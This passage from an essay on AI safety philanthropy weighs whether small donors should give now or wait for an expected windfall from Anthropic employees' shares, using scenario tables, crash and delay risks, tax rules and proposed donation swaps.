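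| Funding if the windfall comes | Otherwise stays at 1 | Otherwise falls to 0.8 | Otherwise falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 4% | 25% | 55% |
| Doubles | 8% | 38% | 69% |
| Grows by 25% | 19% | 64% | 87% |

A donor who expects modest growth and fears a deep cut therefore has to be nearly certain of the windfall before she gives early. A flatter curve doesn't change this conclusion much. In the tenfold example with 10% returns, the square-root curve lowers the 30% threshold to 26% and the 57% threshold to 46%, because it also makes an extra dollar less valuable in a bad year.

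### Who else loses money if AI stocks fall?

If the windfall fails, the most likely cause is a crash in AI stocks, which would also hurt the field's existing funders. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) argues that the budget for checking AI systems increasingly depends on the share prices of the companies being checked. Pollard found sceptics who cited high borrowing costs and recent turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia as reasons to doubt how much money there would be to give away.

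Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked roughly five people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One said that Claude put the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Chen also suspects that a lot of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's own money depends on AI. These are offhand guesses, but they suggest that a donor shouldn't treat the risk of a crash as negligible.

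If Anthropic's stock fell 80%, a good deal of the windfall would remain. The company is worth roughly $2.2 trillion at about $120 a share, so the fall would return it to a little above its February 2026 value. Employees' pledges and the match come to about 800 million shares, which would be worth $19 billion at $24 each. If donors paid out a tenth of that each year and a fifth of the payout went to AI safety, the field would get nearly $400 million a year. If existing funders also halved their giving from $1.85 billion, total funding would be about $1.3 billion, or 70% of this year's level.

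Funding would also probably fall more slowly than share prices. Coefficient has already committed several years of funding to some of its largest grantees, and in 2022 it expected to hold its spending on these causes steady even though Meta's shares had collapsed. For the first year after a crash, 0.8 seems more plausible than 0.5, though a long slump could easily bring it down to 0.5.

It is less clear how much a dollar would matter after a crash. One of Chen's respondents suggested that funding might be worth much less then, presumably because slower AI progress would leave more time to make AI safe. If each unit of safety work mattered half as much after a crash, the 57% threshold would drop to 10%. TNW argues the opposite, that the case for checking AI gets stronger when AI stocks fall, but doesn't explain why. The answer probably depends on what caused the crash. If investors lost faith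 because AI had stopped improving, the work would be less urgent. If the US government shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival, a possibility Chen raises, Anthropic's stock could become worthless while AI advanced as fast as before.

The donor's own savings may fall in the same crash. Some Anthropic employees apparently think an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. Suppose her savings are in a stock fund that would gain 10% if the windfall came but lose 30% in a crash that halved charities' funding. The 57% threshold then falls to 31%, because she would have less to give in the crash, when donations would be most useful. Money kept back for a bad year is better held in something that doesn't depend on AI, such as cash or short-term government bonds.

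### What if the money comes two years late?

A delay is less serious for the donor than a crash. Suppose she expects the windfall next year, but donor-advised funds hold on to the money and it reaches charities two years later than she expected. Funding stays at 1 in the meantime. With savings earning 10% a year, she would have done 21% more good by waiting two years and giving just before the money arrived, so by giving now she did about 17% less good than she could have.

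A donor loses far more by waiting for a delay that doesn't happen than by giving too early. If the windfall arrives next year and multiplies funding by ten, a dollar she saved does only 11% as much good as it would have done now. With the milder assumptions of 4% returns and a doubling of funding, giving two years too early reduces the good her dollar does by about 8%, and giving a year too late reduces it by 48%.

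A likely delay still weakens the case for hurrying. In the tenfold example, if there is a 90% chance that the money comes on time and a 10% chance that it never comes and funding halves, giving now does about 3.1 times as much good as waiting a year. If the chance of it coming on time is instead 60%, with a 30% chance of a two-year delay, the advantage falls to 1.6 times.

### How much is it worth to learn more first?

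Waiting also gives a donor time to change her mind. The commenter on LessWrong would have needed a 70% return to justify waiting if the money had to go to his favourite project. He accepted 40% because he could spend the money on anything, and in a year he might know of something better.

The freedom to choose later makes each dollar worth about 21% more (1.7/1.4 ≈ 1.21). That would be right if, for example, he had a 21% chance of finding a project twice as good, or an 11% chance of finding one three times as good. Both chances seem plausible, given that another donor in the same discussion had changed his mind within a year about which kinds of organisation to fund.

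For a small donor with savings at 4%, this bonus matters most when funding is growing slowly. If funding grows by 25%, giving now does 20% more good on the logarithmic curve before counting the bonus, which cancels that advantage. If funding doubles, giving now does about 58% more good on the logarithmic curve after counting the bonus, or 12% more on the square-root curve.

Another commenter replied that people will be wiser in a year mainly because of what they do in the meantime. If everyone waits, nobody runs the projects that would teach them anything. That is true of the field as a whole, but a small donor can learn from projects that other people pay for, whether or not she gives. Her own gift adds to what everyone knows only if it pays for something nobody else would have tried, such as a first small study in an area that larger funders distrust. Forethought has a related worry about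 the case for saving, which is that giving away large sums well may depend on years of real-world trial and error that even very capable AI couldn't speed up.

Waiting doesn't guarantee learning, either. Someone else pointed out that the donor who regretted his donor-advised fund had never tried to pick a recipient. If he had, he might have discovered sooner that political giving looked better to him. Another reply recommended listing the questions whose answers would change a decision, then finding ways to answer them. Such a list is a better test of whether to wait than a general hope of becoming wiser. For example, a donor has a reason to wait until March if she wants to see whether a charity wins a grant that month. She should leave the 21% bonus out of her calculations if she can't name anything she expects to learn.

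Her values may also change in ways she would now consider worse. Forethought lists this "value drift" among the risks of saving for a long time, and discusses guarding against it by handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with fixed aims. That would be too elaborate for someone with $10,000, who can avoid the problem by giving the money away.

### This month, next summer or 2029

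In December 2025, a donor expecting gifts from Anthropic's employees could have been wrong because the company might fail, its listing might take years, or the employees might want to fund other things. Anthropic has since listed, and contracts now fix the latest dates on which the lockups end. Nobody yet knows what the shares will be worth by then, how much of the money will go to AI safety, or how long it will sit in donor-advised funds.

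Predictions of when the money will arrive are fairly consistent. Before the listing, *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* predicted that money would reach donor-advised funds in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (nescio13, 2026) reports that MacAskill told the *Sunday Times* in late November that the money would "come online in a staggered way over the next year". So charities' budgets are unlikely to jump on the day the lockup ends.

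A gift next summer is a reasonable compromise. If funding in June is 10% above today's level and savings have earned 2%, a dollar will do about 93% as much good then as now. That 7% loss is worth accepting for six months of information, including what the share price has done and whether a favourite charity has found a large funder. The loss grows quickly after that if employees start making grants. If funding has doubled by December 2027, a saved dollar will do 52% as much good as one given today.

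A gift this month is better than one in June when the recipient has an immediate use for the money, such as keeping a researcher it would otherwise lose in February. The donor would learn little by waiting, and the opportunity would be gone by then.

Gifts planned for 2029 are harder to judge. Suppose there is a 60% chance that funding has tripled by then, a 25% chance that it is where it is now, and a 15% chance that a crash has halved it. After three years at 4%, a saved dollar is expected to do

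1.125 × (0.6/3 + 0.25 + 0.15 × 2) = 0.84

times as much good as a dollar given now. Giving now does about 19% more. The crash supplies 40% of the value of waiting, although it has only a 15% chance of happening. If the chance of a crash is 25% and the chance of tripling is 50%, waiting is slightly better.

Some donors would discount the 2029 gift further because they expect powerful AI before then. The LessWrong post that urged stockholders to sell points out that AI stocks will probably do best if AI advances quickly, which would also leave the least time for safety work. If a donor thinks work in 2029 will matter half as much as work now, giving the money now is better in either version of the example. Without such a view, she has a stronger case for bringing forward next year's gift than one from several years away, and good reason to keep some of the later money as insurance.

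She can also bring forward only the money she already has. Few people should borrow to give early, because three years of interest at 10% would add a third to the cost of the gift, while giving early gains 19%.

### All now, half now, or a donor-advised fund?

The table compares a small donor's options for $10,000 of savings that earn 4%. It shows the good each option does as an equivalent amount given today, again assuming logarithmic value.

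| Choice | Funding doubles | Funding grows 25% | Funding halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give all now | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Give half now, half next year | 7,600 | 9,160 | 15,400 |
| Give all next year | 5,200 | 8,320 | 20,800 |
| Pay into a donor-advised fund now, grant next year | 5,200 | 8,320 | 20,800 |

If the three outcomes have chances of 55%, 35% and 10%, waiting is worth an expected $7,850 or so. Giving everything now does 27% more good, and waiting would match it only if she put the chance of halving at about 25%. If she also expects to learn enough for the 21% bonus, waiting is worth about $9,530, and giving now is only 5% better. A donor with something definite to learn can reasonably give now or wait.

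Splitting always falls between the other two choices. It never has the highest expected value for a donor whose gift is too small to change how much good the next dollar does. Splitting makes sense mainly as protection against a bad guess, or when the gift is large compared with the charity's budget, as in Kaufman's example.

The last two rows are the same, apart from any fees or difference in investment returns, because the charity gets the money on the same date in both. Paying into a donor-advised fund this month brings forward only the tax deduction, and the money can't later go to a student or a lobbying group.

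The tax benefit can still be worthwhile. From 2026, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 limits the saving for donors who itemise to 35 cents per dollar, in addition to the floor of 0.5% of income. Those who don't itemise can deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple filing jointly, but gifts to donor-advised funds don't count.

These rules favour putting two years' gifts into one. The single donor who earns $150,000, gives $10,000 a year and pays tax at 24% might also have $8,000 of other deductions. The standard deduction, which she gets without itemising, is $16,100 in 2026. If she gives every year, her itemised deductions come to $17,250, so itemising saves her only $276 a year. If she gives $20,000 this year and nothing next year, itemising saves her $2,676 this year. Combining the gifts therefore saves her about $2,100 more over the two years, which is more than a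 tenth of what she gives. The saving is the same whether she gives to a charity or a donor-advised fund, so the fund has no extra benefit if she already knows whom to support.

### Can a small donor trade with an employee?

An employee with locked-up stock may want to fund something now, while a small donor with cash might prefer to have more to give later. Manifund (2025) proposed a swap that would give both what they want.

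In its example, Alice works at Anthropic and wants to give $100,000 to MATS. She puts $25,000 of stock into an account at Manifund, and Anthropic's 3-to-1 match brings the account to $100,000. Dave, who gives away $200,000 a year, deposits $100,000 in cash. They swap, so Alice can send the cash to MATS immediately and Dave holds the shares. If the stock rises fivefold by 2028 and Anthropic goes public, Dave will have $500,000 to give to charities of his choice.

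Alice can fund urgent work while money is scarce, and she protects part of her giving against a fall in Anthropic's stock. She also gives according to her present values, which may change by 2028. Dave gets a stake in a company he couldn't otherwise invest in. Manifund thought this stake would give him more influence if Anthropic did well.

Dave would gain less from the bargain than it seems, because other donors' Anthropic stock would rise along with his. He would probably still have come out ahead in this case. The example valued Anthropic at $60 billion, and the company listed at $1.5 trillion, 25 times as much. New shares would have reduced his gain somewhat, but AI safety funding only a little more than tripled between 2025 and 2026. He would still have to sell his shares and find good uses for the money before other donors' money arrived.

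The swap never became a working programme. In late April 2025, Manifund still thought it was important, but reported that Anthropic wasn't very interested and was setting up its own arrangement with donor-advised funds. The swap needed Anthropic's cooperation because of restrictions in staff contracts.

Anthropic's listing has removed much of the reason to try again. Anyone can now buy its shares, so Dave no longer needs Alice to get them, and Alice only has to wait until spring. The idea may still suit OpenAI's employees, whose stock remains private, if OpenAI allows it.

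In a looser deal, the employee would promise to support the small donor's choices later, and she would have to trust him to do it. Putting the money in a donor-advised fund wouldn't fully bind him, because the fund's provider would legally control it and he could only recommend grants. If she expects funding to double, she should ask for at least $2 of later giving for each dollar she gives now, and more to cover the risk that he doesn't pay. He would also have the least to repay her with in a crash, when she would most want the money.

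Trades between kinds of recipient are more promising, because both sides can give on the same day. One LessWrong commenter suggested such a trade to the donor who regretted putting money in a donor-advised fund. The donor could use his fund to support a 501(c)(3) that someone else liked, and that person could give the same amount to an organisation the fund couldn't support.

The equity match makes the possible gains larger. If an early Anthropic employee sells stock within his matching cap to give $1,000 to a lobbying group, he passes up about $5,700 for his donor-advised fund. Suppose instead that a small donor gives the lobbying group the $1,000 she had planned to give to a research charity, and the employee recommends a $3,000 grant from his fund to that charity. The charity gets three times as much as she had planned to give, and the employee gives up $3,000 of charitable money instead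 of $5,700.

They would first need to agree on the value of both gifts. They would also need to check with a lawyer and the fund's provider, because US law penalises donors who get more than an incidental benefit from a donor-advised fund's grant. The legal fees could easily exceed the $2,000 gain to her charity.
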